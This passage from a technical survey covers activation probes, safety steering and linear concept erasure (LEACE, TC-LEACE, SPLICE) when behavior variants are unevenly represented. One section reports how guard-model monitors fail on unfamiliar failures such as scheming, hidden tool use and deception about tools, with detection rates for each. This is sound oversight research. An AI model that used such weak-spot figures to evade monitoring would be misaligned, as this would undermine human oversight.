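In the first column of results, every true answer follows an ordinary system prompt and every false one follows a character prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting the prompt. In the second column, both answers follow the character prompt, and two of the probes fall below chance. In the last column, the user asks for an answer in a particular format, such as 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct sum is in round brackets and the wrong one is in square brackets. The first four probes almost always prefer the wrong answer in the requested format.

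The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. A third of its training examples are yes-or-no questions with a system prompt requiring the false answer. Both answers appear in the training data, and the label depends only on which one is true. The rest are affirmative and negated statements, much like the training data in the first row. The huge DolusChat set lacks this combination, and its probe does worst on the formatting test.

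The perfect score on formatting is unsurprising because the added examples were designed to separate truth from obedience. The improvement on the characters is better evidence of generalization, since none of the training examples involves playing a character. Other gaps remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

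The type of probe matters here too. If two thirds of the true statements and one third of the false ones are obedient, a difference-in-means direction would still contain a third of the difference between obeying and disobeying. A trained probe can remove this remaining part, since relying on obedience now leads to mistakes on the added examples.

### Monitors for unfamiliar failures

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger leave-one-variant-out test. It uses guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label whole conversations as safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning can adjust all of a guard model's layers to handle different failures in different ways, so the results are only indirect evidence about a single direction. But a single direction is less able to fit several forms, and there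 is little reason to expect it to perform better on missing ones.

Existing guard models were trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a kind of failure missing from it. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. A guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but only 37.1% of scheming, 2.8% of hidden tool use and none of the insecure code. It caught an average of 31.3% across the seven unfamiliar kinds, lower than the reported average of 38.8%, which includes the familiar conversations.

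If adding six of the seven kinds to the training data improves detection of the seventh, the gain might come from the diversity of the data or from a single closely related kind. Two of the kinds involve deception about software tools, for example, and training on one helps with the other. To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues compared two monitors. For the "union", they trained six guard models, each on the original data plus one of the six kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The "all-but-one" monitor is one guard model trained on the original data and all six kinds. Both can benefit from a closely related kind, but only the all-but-one monitor can combine what it learns from several kinds. The table shows the share of conversations caught by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B.

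| Kind left out | Original data only | Union of six models | One model, all six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |

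For scheming, the single model beat the union in all six base models tested. In this case, the monitor apparently learned something from a mix of failures that it could not have learned from any one kind. For most other kinds of failure, the two were close or the union did better.

The comparison slightly favors the union. Each of its six models may flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so the union's false-alarm rate can reach 6%, and tolerating more false alarms makes it easier to catch failures. Comparing the single model with the one trained only on the original data avoids this problem, since both have a 1% false-alarm rate. In that comparison, more diverse training data rarely reduced detection, but the benefit was uneven. With Gemma 2 27B, detection of jailbreaks stayed at 49%, and detection of attempts to control the user fell from 84.7% to 81.5%.

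Feng and colleagues also tried flagging conversations for being unlike the training data. One measure they used was Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an activation lies from the average training example, relative to how much the training examples vary in that direction. Adding it to the Gemma 2 9B guard model raised average detection over the seven unfamiliar kinds from 31.3% to 38.1%. It also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili, because the training data contained none. Including 20 Swahili examples in the training data cut this to 7.6% and left average detection unchanged.

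### A handful of positives

A few examples of the unwanted behavior can also be enough to train a usable probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty with as few as one positive example. They compared balanced sets with sets that had the same positives but many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the best five probe types by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007.

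The noise in a difference-in-means suggests why. Its variance is proportional to

1/n₊ + 1/n₋,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives, if both groups scatter equally. Five of each give 0.4, and five positives with 1,750 negatives give 0.2. With 100 positives, the extra negatives again cut the variance almost in half, but only from 0.02 to 0.01, where there is little left to gain. No number of negatives can bring it below 1/n₊.

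The advantage didn't clearly carry over from emails to text messages. On spam texts, the probes with 1 to 10 positives and extra negatives scored 0.012 higher on AUROC but caught 3 percentage points less spam at a 1% false-alarm rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam emails. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made performance worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails.

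All of this concerns datasets with few positives in total, which is different from having few examples of one variant among many of another. It applies most directly to a researcher who trains a separate probe for breakfast questions on 10 refusals and many compliant answers. Those answers should also be to questions that the model can't really answer, so that the two classes don't differ in topic.

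### Steering on harms that the vectors never covered

Steering can raise a model's average safety score while making it less safe in one category of harm. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, compared ways of making models respond safely to prompts in seven categories of harm, including privacy violations, self-harm and violence. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one earlier method, K-Steering, raised the average rate of safe responses from 72.4% to 77.7% but lowered the rate on self-harm from 86.5% to 70.0%. The lowest rate in any category also rose, from 60.5% to 70.0%, because self-harm had started near the top, so the loss is visible only when each category is compared separately.

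Wang and colleagues' own method, CAM-Steer, computes a difference-in-means direction for each of seven categories, pointing from unsafe prompts to safe ones. For each new prompt, it weights the directions by how strongly it estimates each category is present, then rotates the activation toward their weighted combination, rotating further when the estimated risk is higher. On Qwen3-8B, CAM-Steer raised the average rate of safe responses from 86.4% to 93.8%.

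With a single pooled direction and a single risk detector, Qwen's rate was only 88.0%. The direction seems to account for less of the loss than the detector, since Qwen still reached 91.9% with separate detectors and equal weight on all seven directions. In Llama, the direction and the detector contributed about equally to the loss from pooling. In Gemma, the direction accounted for the entire 1.3-point loss.

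The researchers then tested the same seven directions on seven other categories, including animal abuse, misinformation and terrorism, with 200 prompts per category. Qwen's rate of safe responses rose from 94.07% to 95.57%, or 21 more safe responses out of 1,400. The gains ranged from zero for controversial politics to six responses each for terrorism and unethical but nonviolent behavior.

The gain looks small partly because Qwen already handled these prompts well. CAM-Steer eliminated about a quarter of the unsafe responses in the new categories, compared with just over half in the original seven. But prompts in this dataset can have several labels, and a prompt about terrorism may also be labeled as violence, one of the original categories. Some prompts in the new categories may therefore resemble those in the original seven.

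## What does a skewed mix do to concept erasure?

A test on breakfast questions would show that a 90/10 refusal vector detects them poorly. The corresponding failure in erasure is easier to miss, because erasing the vector passes the standard test on the pooled data even though nearly all of the minority's difference remains.

### Why equal means are enough

*LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can beat the best constant guess on any convex measure of error if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. The means are equal exactly when every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with the label.

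The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score at the class mean. Under a convex error such as cross-entropy, spreading scores around their average never lowers the expected error, so the classifier does no better than it would if every example sat at its class mean. When the class means are equal, every example would then get the same score, so the classifier can't beat a constant guess. If the means differ, a classifier whose scores vary slightly along the difference between them beats the constant guess under cross-entropy.

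With two classes, a simple projection that subtracts each activation's component along the difference-in-means D makes the means equal. LEACE does so too, but with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. It first whitens them, which means rescaling the space so that they vary equally in all directions. It then projects out the direction that covaries with the label, and undoes the whitening:

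r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation, W whitens, P projects onto the whitened covariance between activations and label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For a two-class label, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − D · (DᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (DᵀΣ⁻¹D),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE thus moves every activation along the difference-in-means, just as the simple projection does. The two methods differ only in how far they move each one.

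An example from *LEACE* has positives at (1, 2) and (−1, 0) and negatives at (1, 0) and (−1, −2), so the difference between the class means, D, is (0, 2). The simple projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which gives an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which gives an average squared change of 1. Both methods make the class means equal, but LEACE changes the points less because the first coordinate partly predicts the second.

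The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, which tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, linear probes on new images had an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55 after erasure, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The guarantee also holds only for the distribution used to fit the eraser, which includes the mix of variants.

### The remainders cancel at 90/10

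When the two variant directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2, projecting out their 90/10 average leaves 0.11 of the majority's difference and 0.95 of the minority's. These remainders point in opposite directions, with lengths in the ratio 1 to 9. Weighted by the variants' shares, each comes to 0.095, so they cancel and the pooled difference-in-means is zero.

Suppose each variant's positives and negatives were 3 standard deviations apart before the erasure. The AUROC of a probe for breakfast refusals alone then drops only from 0.983 to 0.978. The same probe gets 0.41 on refusals about bombs, slightly worse than guessing, because their remainder points the other way. If the two variants have the same midpoint, its AUROC on the pooled 90/10 data is 0.49. On a test set with equal numbers of both variants, the remainders no longer cancel, and the difference between the means is 0.42, down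 from 0.77 before the erasure.

Balancing the set before fitting the eraser does not solve the problem, as the table shows.

| Cosine between variant directions | 90/10 erased: majority keeps | 90/10 erased: minority keeps | 50/50 erased: each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Erasing one direction can't fully remove two different ones, so some of each variant's difference survives at any mix. An eraser built from a 50/50 mix leaves an equal share of each. For the matched knowledge and safety refusals of Son and colleagues, which have a typical cosine of 0.75, a 90/10 mix would leave 61% of the minority variant's difference, while a 50/50 mix would leave 35% of each variant's.

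Whitening changes the lengths of the remainders, but their weighted sum is still zero. Any linear eraser that sends D to zero also sends 0.9d₁ + 0.1d₂ to zero, so the minority's remainder must be nine times as long as the majority's and point the opposite way. If the activations vary five times as much along the majority's direction as perpendicular to it, LEACE leaves remainders of length 0.24 for the majority and 2.12 for the minority, instead of 0.11 and 0.95. The minority's difference has more than doubled in length, but it isn't easier to detect, because the activations also spread out more along that line.

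*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves more generally that LEACE leaves a linear signal in at least one of two groups whenever their directions are nonzero and not parallel, even if the concept is equally common in both.

### A clean test on chest X-rays

The same work measures the effect in image embeddings instead of a language model's activations. The researchers took 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand and erased information about whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment, from the embeddings. The diagnosis, whether the patient had a collapsed lung, corresponds to the variant.

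After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the eraser, as the theorem requires. On new images with the same diagnosis, a logistic regression that also received the diagnosis scored 0.606, down from 0.822 before erasure. The combined attack, which could also use a neural network, scored 0.771, down from 0.870.

Some of what the eraser left behind on new images was due to sampling error. To exclude that error, the researchers fitted the eraser on the same images they tested. Logistic regression still reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses, so a small linear signal survived even though the pooled means were equal.

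About 88% of the patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube, so the erased direction also contained part of the diagnosis. This example therefore doesn't isolate the effect of unequal shares. The cancellation for matched 90/10 shares follows from the algebra alone.

Erasure has a similar limit in a language model. *LEACE* reports erasing gender from BERT embeddings of biographies and measuring how much more often a classifier recognized the professions of people of one gender than of the other. The typical gap within a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose back to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings.

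### When the erased concept overlaps with a useful one

If the positives and negatives have different mixes of topics, the eraser removes part of the topic and leaves part of the behavior. Suppose refusal has the same direction, of length 1, for dangerous and harmless requests, and the two topics differ by a perpendicular vector of length 2. If dangerous requests make up 90% of the refusals and half of the compliant answers, D has refusal and topic components of (1, 0.8). Projecting it out leaves 62% of the length of the refusal difference within each topic and removes 22% of the length of the difference between the topics.

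Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, varied such an overlap in steps. Their method, Obliviator, repeatedly trains small networks to remove a representation's dependence on an attribute, including nonlinear dependence. They erased the dialect of tweets, African-American or Standard American English, and measured how well a classifier could still tell happy tweets from sad ones. In the 80% split, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table gives sentiment accuracy at successive stages of erasure.

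| Accuracy at guessing the dialect | 50% split | 60% split | 70% split | 80% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Nearly complete erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one percentage point with no overlap, but by almost 15 points in the 80% split. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how strongly the representation depends on dialect.

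Even a perfect estimate of what to erase would leave a limit on sentiment accuracy, because sentiment itself predicts dialect in data with the 80% skew. If a classifier has sentiment accuracy a in both dialects, guessing the dialect from its answer is correct 0.2 + 0.6a of the time. Keeping this at 55% limits a to about 58%, close to the 57.8% in the table. The match may be partly luck, because sentiment accuracy before erasure fell as the skew grew, which suggests that the test tweets were less skewed than the training tweets.

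This experiment tests the effect of a confound between dialect and sentiment. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, the 80% split makes 80% of the African-American English tweets happy but only 20% of the others, so the difference between the dialects contains 0.6 times the difference between the sentiments. If 80% of the tweets in both dialects were happy, the set would be just as lopsided, but sentiment would cancel out of the difference between the dialects. The results therefore don't show what a 90/10 mix of refusals does when the compliant answers have the same mix.

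Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) state in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that if the content worth keeping reveals the concept, no method can erase all of the concept and keep all of the content. In their simulation, a slight dependence between the concept and the content caused only slight damage.

### Probes remove too much

Earlier erasure methods had a further problem because they relied on trained probes. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe for the concept, projects the probe's weights out of the representation, and repeats until new probes fail. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that such a probe can use features of a correlated task even when the concept's own features would classify every example perfectly. A maximum-margin probe does so whenever the task features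 also separate the concept's classes among the examples nearest the boundary, because using them widens the margin. Projecting out the probe then damages the task features, and enough repetitions can reduce the whole representation to zero.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that did not use the concept, so a good erasure method would leave their accuracy unchanged. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP reduced this classifier to random guessing at every nonzero correlation tested between the contradiction and negation labels. On artificial text, accuracy fell to chance even without a correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

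Stopping erasure early did not help. In the artificial set where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, Kumar and colleagues found that when the classifier's accuracy first dropped, adding or removing the concept changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before erasure. Erasure had made the classifier depend on a concept it previously ignored.

LEACE avoids much of this damage by using class means, so it needs only one direction for a two-class label. It removed 17 dimensions to erase parts of speech from BERT, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the concept readable. But if the concept and task labels are correlated, the difference between the class means also contains task information, and LEACE removes that too.

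*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, a method that makes the concept's covariance with the activations zero and also keeps the task's covariance with them unchanged. When the concept has two classes, SPLICE moves activations along D, as LEACE does. The distances are set so that the difference between the task classes' average activations stays the same.

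One experiment applied LEACE and SPLICE to the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, aiming to remove gender stereotypes about professions but keep factual gender, as in "waitress". Before erasure, each step up a stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. This factor fell to 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLICE. The factor for factual gender was 15.7 before erasure, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. SPLICE kept the factual signal but also strengthened its effect on the output, so preserving the covariance does not guarantee unchanged behavior.

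The advantage disappears if someone retrains a linear classifier on the erased activations without limiting its weights. Holsteg and colleagues prove that the classifier then makes the same predictions with any eraser that removes the same direction. The choice between LEACE and SPLICE therefore matters mainly when the rest of the model stays fixed, as when a researcher edits activations inside a language model. Neither method solves the cancellation problem, because both erase only the pooled direction.

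### Erasing one direction per variant

To remove refusal within both variants, the eraser has to remove both variant directions. LEACE can do this with a label that has several columns, because it makes the covariance with every column zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses one column per group, containing the concept label minus its group average for examples in that group and zero for all other examples. This method, TC-LEACE, gives the positives and negatives within each group the same mean, but doesn't force different groups to have the same mean. A label with a column for each of the four combinations of topic and response would also erase the difference between the bomb and breakfast topics.

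Once both variant differences are zero, they stay zero at any mix of the two variants. If the refusals and compliant answers in a test set differ in topic, refusals could still be identified by topic, but not through anything specific to refusing.

On the chest X-rays, TC-LEACE preserved more useful information than pooled LEACE, even though it could remove two directions instead of one. A linear probe for a collapsed lung had an AUROC of 0.907 before erasure, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. The combined attack to detect the tube within each diagnosis scored about the same after either method, at 0.771 and 0.767. When the researchers fitted TC-LEACE on the images they tested, the performance of logistic regression fell to about chance in both groups.

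TC-LEACE acknowledges that the gain comes from the strong overlap between tube and diagnosis. In the celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly related, the advantage across all pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the most weakly related third of pairs, TC-LEACE lost very slightly more accuracy than LEACE on one measure, probably because it removes a second direction.

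The damage from erasure depends more on what the erased directions contain than on their number, so erasing more directions need not do much harm if little else depends on them. *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing equally many random directions left the error at 0.69.

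Erasing the second direction too can remove useful information, as the earlier agreement example shows. Suppose genuine agreement points along g + t and sycophantic agreement along g − t, where g stands for agreeing and t for being correct. Erasing both directions removes g and t, so a linear probe can no longer recover from the activations whether the answer is correct. Erasing only the balanced average removes g and keeps t. For the refusals, the second direction separates "I don't know" from "that would be dangerous", a distinction the model may need for other purposes.

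A rare variant also needs enough examples. In the chest X-rays, only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and about 100 of these were available for fitting the eraser in a space of 768 dimensions. On new images from that group, logistic regression detected the tube slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (0.651 compared with 0.608).

As a rough estimate, using the earlier noise level (s² = 24) and assuming the bomb direction is known exactly, projecting out both directions with only 10 breakfast pairs leaves about 83% of the breakfast difference on new questions. That is not much less than the 95% left by the pooled eraser. With 100 breakfast pairs, 44% remains, and with 1,000, 15%. The difference would be exactly zero on the 10 pairs themselves, so the failure would show up only on new breakfast questions.

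Erasing one direction per variant is therefore better when the variant directions clearly differ, each variant has hundreds of examples, and the erasure has to work for every variant or for an unknown future mix. If the directions are nearly parallel, the pooled eraser works almost as well and is less likely to remove something useful. A researcher who wants to remove only one variant can erase its direction alone, as Ying and colleagues did with single kinds of truth, but this also removes whatever that variant shares with the others.

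## How can a skewed mix be detected and corrected?

Most ways of correcting a skewed mix require knowing which variant each example belongs to, so the researcher with 100 refusals must first label them. With the labels, the researcher can also check whether the 90/10 split matters in this model before changing anything. Sometimes it is best to collect more examples instead of reweighting the existing ones.

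### Listing and tagging the variants

The list of variants should come from the behavior itself, because a list drawn from the dataset would omit any variant the dataset lacks. For refusal, the 11 groups of Joad and colleagues are a good starting point. Besides incomplete requests, the researcher's set lacks requests that exceed the model's abilities and requests that treat the model as human.

The researcher then tags each example, including the compliant answers, which are tagged by the kind of request they answer. Both sides need tags because a confound can only be found by comparing their counts. Here both sides are split 90/10, so there is no confound. If the shares differed, the researcher would need to fix that first.

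To label their prompts by topic, Joad and colleagues had a language model describe each prompt's subject in its own words, then grouped the descriptions. They didn't tell the model which refusal group a prompt came from, so it couldn't repeat the group's name.

Labels are least certain for borderline examples of a behavior. Three of the researchers judged whether a model's replies to 450 XSTest prompts were refusals, and they disagreed on about 11%. They typically disagreed about replies that asked for clarification, or that mentioned a limitation and then gave partial help. Dropping every ambiguous example would therefore tend to remove the rarer, non-safety refusals and make the skew worse.

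Sometimes the variants in a dataset are unknown. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) looked for them by training a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on difference vectors. To get these vectors, they matched each token's activation in an unsafe reply from a safety dataset with the most similar activation from the safe replies, and subtracted. To name a feature, they steered the model with it and had a language model describe what changed.

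In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Hiramatsu and colleagues found features for cyberattacks, explosives, human trafficking and misinformation, among others. At one layer, steering with the pooled "unsafe" vector mostly produced text about cyberattacks. Some features represented rejecting a request, for example by calling it illegal, even though they came from unsafe replies. Removing one such feature from the pooled vector raised the harmful-compliance score under steering from 0.057 to 0.352. In three other combinations of model and layer, the gain was between 0.002 and 0.070.

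The method can reveal a variant that nobody listed, but it may miss a rare one. An autoencoder learns to reduce its average error, so it is unlikely to use one of 16 features for a variant that makes up 1% of the data.

### One direction per variant, with its noise

The researcher next computes one direction from the 90 dangerous requests and another from the 10 unanswerable questions. To see how noisy each one is, they can split a variant's pairs in half at random, compute a direction from each half, and repeat this many times to get an average cosine r between the halves. If s² is again the variance of the differences relative to the squared length of their mean, two directions from m pairs each have a cosine of about

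r = 1 / (1 + s²/m).

Two very different noise levels are plausible. Braun measured a convergence for steering vectors that corresponds to an s² of about 20, which gives r = 0.2 for two sets of five breakfast pairs. Joad and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.98 when they redrew 32 prompts, which corresponds to an s² of about 0.65 and gives r = 0.88. The noise in their data is probably higher than this estimate, because some groups had fewer than 64 refusal prompts, so the redrawn sets must have overlapped.

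Noise also makes the variants look more different than they are. The direction computed from all of a variant's pairs has a cosine of about √(2r/(1 + r)) with the direction that unlimited data would give. At s² = 20, this cosine is 0.90 for the 90 dangerous requests and 0.58 for the 10 unanswerable questions. If the true cosine between the two variants is 0.75, the measured cosine will be about 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.58 = 0.39. Dividing the measured cosine by the other two factors recovers the true value, but only roughly when one variant has ten pairs.

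### The cosine and transfer matrices

With more than two variants, the cosines form a matrix, and clustering can show which variants belong together. A second matrix shows how well a probe trained on each variant works on every other. For the two kinds of refusal, Son and colleagues measured these accuracies in Gemma-2-9B:

| Probe trained on | Tested on safety refusals | Tested on knowledge refusals |
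|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals | 86% | 86% |
| Knowledge refusals | 59% | 96% |

A probe trained only on safety refusals scores 10 points lower on knowledge refusals than a probe trained on knowledge refusals, while a probe trained only on knowledge refusals loses 27 points on safety refusals. At least for detection, a set with 90% dangerous requests is therefore less harmful than one with the opposite skew.

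Plain cosines are a poor substitute for the transfer matrix. The cosine weighted by the variation in the test data, which Ying and colleagues used for truth probes, predicts transfer much better. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extends this to gender classification and general language tasks. Across the models, layers and tasks tested, the weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 6% to 72% for the plain cosine.

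They also explain why plotting a probe's AUROC against its weighted cosine with the best probe for the test data gives nearly a straight line. Let z be the distance between the probe's mean scores for positives and negatives, in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(z/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The weighted cosine is about z/√(4 + z²). Both rise with z and level off in a similar way. At z = 1 the AUROC is 0.76 and the cosine is 0.45, and at z = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71.

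The relationship weakened when a difference-in-means direction replaced the trained reference probe, with the share of variation explained falling from 98% to 79%. In practice, it is simpler to test the transfer directly and then use Checkervarty's formula to convert the transfer scores into a rough estimate of how many more examples a trained probe needs.

### Equal weights

The most obvious correction is to compute a direction for each variant and average them with equal weight, whatever each variant's share of the dataset. This requires enough examples of each variant to estimate its direction. Ten breakfast pairs may be too few, because the noise in their direction now has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1.

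The table shows how well several vectors would match the two true variant directions, assuming these have equal length and a cosine of 0.75, as in the matched refusals of Son and colleagues. "Noisy" means s² = 20 and "quiet" means s² = 0.65.

| Vector | Noisy: dangerous | Noisy: unanswerable | Quiet: dangerous | Quiet: unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 90 and 10 pairs | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
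| Weights of 70/30 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Equal weights | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 10 and 10 pairs, discarding 80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| A separate direction for each | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 90 and 90 pairs, adding 80 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Equal weights work well when the data has little noise. In noisy data, they barely improve the match with the unanswerable questions (from 0.72 to 0.73) and substantially reduce the match with the dangerous requests. If the set had 98 and 2 pairs, equal weights would reduce both matches, from 0.91 to 0.47 for the majority and from 0.69 to 0.47 for the minority. For a 90/10 split, weights of 70/30 are a reasonable compromise, but collecting 80 more unanswerable breakfast questions is much better.

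Equal weights help more when the variants differ more. At a cosine of 0.2 and the higher noise level, they would raise the minority's match from 0.27 to 0.56 but lower the majority's from 0.90 to 0.56.

Joad and colleagues tested equal shares on real refusals by building one direction from three refusal prompts per group and another from five. They compared these with a direction from 32 refusals in a single dataset, WildGuardMix, and with a fourth that drew on all the groups but used only short questions that the model clearly refused. All four used the same harmless prompts as negatives. The table shows the share of a model's refusals that disappeared when the researchers removed each direction. Each figure is an average over five random draws, except the one for the single-dataset direction, which used one fixed set.

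| Refusal prompts behind the direction | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 from each of 11 groups | 45.8% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| 5 from each of 11 groups | 43.3% | 29.6% | 27.0% |
| 32 from one dataset | 75.8% | 60.5% | 87.1% |
| Short questions, clear refusals, all groups | 78.9% | 65.5% | 51.4% |

Taking equal shares from each group did worse on its own than using the single dataset in all three models. The paper's main text says the 87.1% for Qwen came from a pool mixed from all the groups, but the appendix lists it under the single dataset. The choice of prompts evidently mattered more than how evenly the pool covered the groups. The harmless prompts all came from WildGuardMix, so the mixed pools also had a mismatch between positives and negatives that equal shares among the refusals couldn't remove.

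### Subsampling

Subsampling discards examples from the larger variants until all variants are the same size. For difference-in-means, it estimates the same vector as equal weighting but loses information, as the table of cosines shows. Averaging the vectors from many random subsamples would give the equal-weight vector.

Subsampling makes more sense for a probe trained to the maximum margin, because removing examples can move the boundary, while giving some examples more weight doesn't. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that more sophisticated methods for imbalanced data had shown no clear advantage over subsampling. But subsampling cuts every variant to the size of the smallest, so if that one has ten examples, the probe has only ten of each to learn from in a space with thousands of dimensions.

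### Matching positives and negatives

If a variant's share differs between the two sides, the researcher can reweight the negatives to match the positives. This removes the confound for every tagged variant, provided each has examples on both sides. It does not correct for untagged differences, such as length.

Building matched examples from scratch is more thorough but takes more work. Son and colleagues started with 384 pairs of refusal prompts, found suitable controls for 269, and kept 213 after testing them on their models. This kind of filtering keeps the clear cases, so a well-matched set can underrepresent ambiguous forms of a behavior, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs may.

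### Keeping several directions

The researcher can keep a separate direction for each variant instead of looking for the best compromise between them. A monitor would flag a reply if either score passes its threshold. If each threshold allows 1% false alarms, the two together can produce up to 2%, so both have to be somewhat stricter to keep the total at 1%.

A steering method with a separate direction for each variant must choose one for each request, as CAM-Steer does by estimating the category of harm. If it chooses wrongly, it applies the wrong direction, and it has no direction for a request from an unlisted variant. Targeted deception probes have the same weakness.

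Computing a separate direction for each variant also leaves out the other variant's examples, which can help. In the noisy case, the plain 90/10 average matches the breakfast direction better (0.72) than a vector computed from the ten breakfast pairs alone (0.58). Keeping two directions is useful when the variants clearly differ and each has enough data.

### GRACE and the measure of granularity

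None of these remedies helps if the direction changes from one input to the next. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the direction changes for 20 concepts, including humor, sycophancy, hallucination and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, a language model wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions. The tested model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer. The tested models were Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 27 billion and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion.

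Let A be the average cosine between all pairs of difference vectors, and γ the average for pairs that share a question. The concept's granularity is

G = γ / A,

averaged over layers. If the cosine averages 0.6 within questions and 0.5 overall, G is 1.2, meaning that the instructions agree better on a single question than across questions. A value below 1 means that the five instruction pairs disagree with one another more than the questions do. Random noise shrinks γ and A by about the same factor, so it mostly cancels out.

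The researchers then searched for the best steering layer and strength, scoring each combination from 0 to 100 by averaging how strongly the text expressed the concept and how coherent it was. Granularity correlated at 0.44 with the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score, and at −0.46 with the best score itself. (The body of the paper gives a rank correlation of 0.37 for the number of trials.) Concepts whose direction varies more between questions thus tend to be harder to steer, but granularity explains only about a fifth of the variation in either measure.

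These correlations combine data from all three models, and Gemma 3 has both the lowest average granularity and the highest scores, so differences between models may explain part of the relationship. However, most of the correlations within single models were also significant.

Robertson and colleagues also split the variation in direction by source. On average, 42% came from the question, 16% from the instruction pair and 42% from the particular combination of the two. This last share includes noise because each combination occurred only once. They conclude that no single vector can capture the part due to the question.

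Their workflow, GRACE, uses such measurements to choose which layers to search when steering. Limiting the search to the 15 layers where the difference vectors agree best just before the answer begins cut the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2. This noticeably hurt steering in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, usually because the layers that agreed best before the answer were not those that agreed best during it. In such cases, GRACE searches the best layers from both measurements.

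Granularity is a poor detector of a rare variant, however, because the set appears more uniform as the variant becomes rarer. Suppose 10 of the 100 questions evoke a form of the behavior whose direction has a cosine of 0.75 with the direction from the other questions, and the instruction pairs otherwise agree. G is then 1.05, compared with 1.14 if half the questions evoke that form. Neither value stands out within the measured range of 0.73 to 1.30.

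### Normalizing the differences

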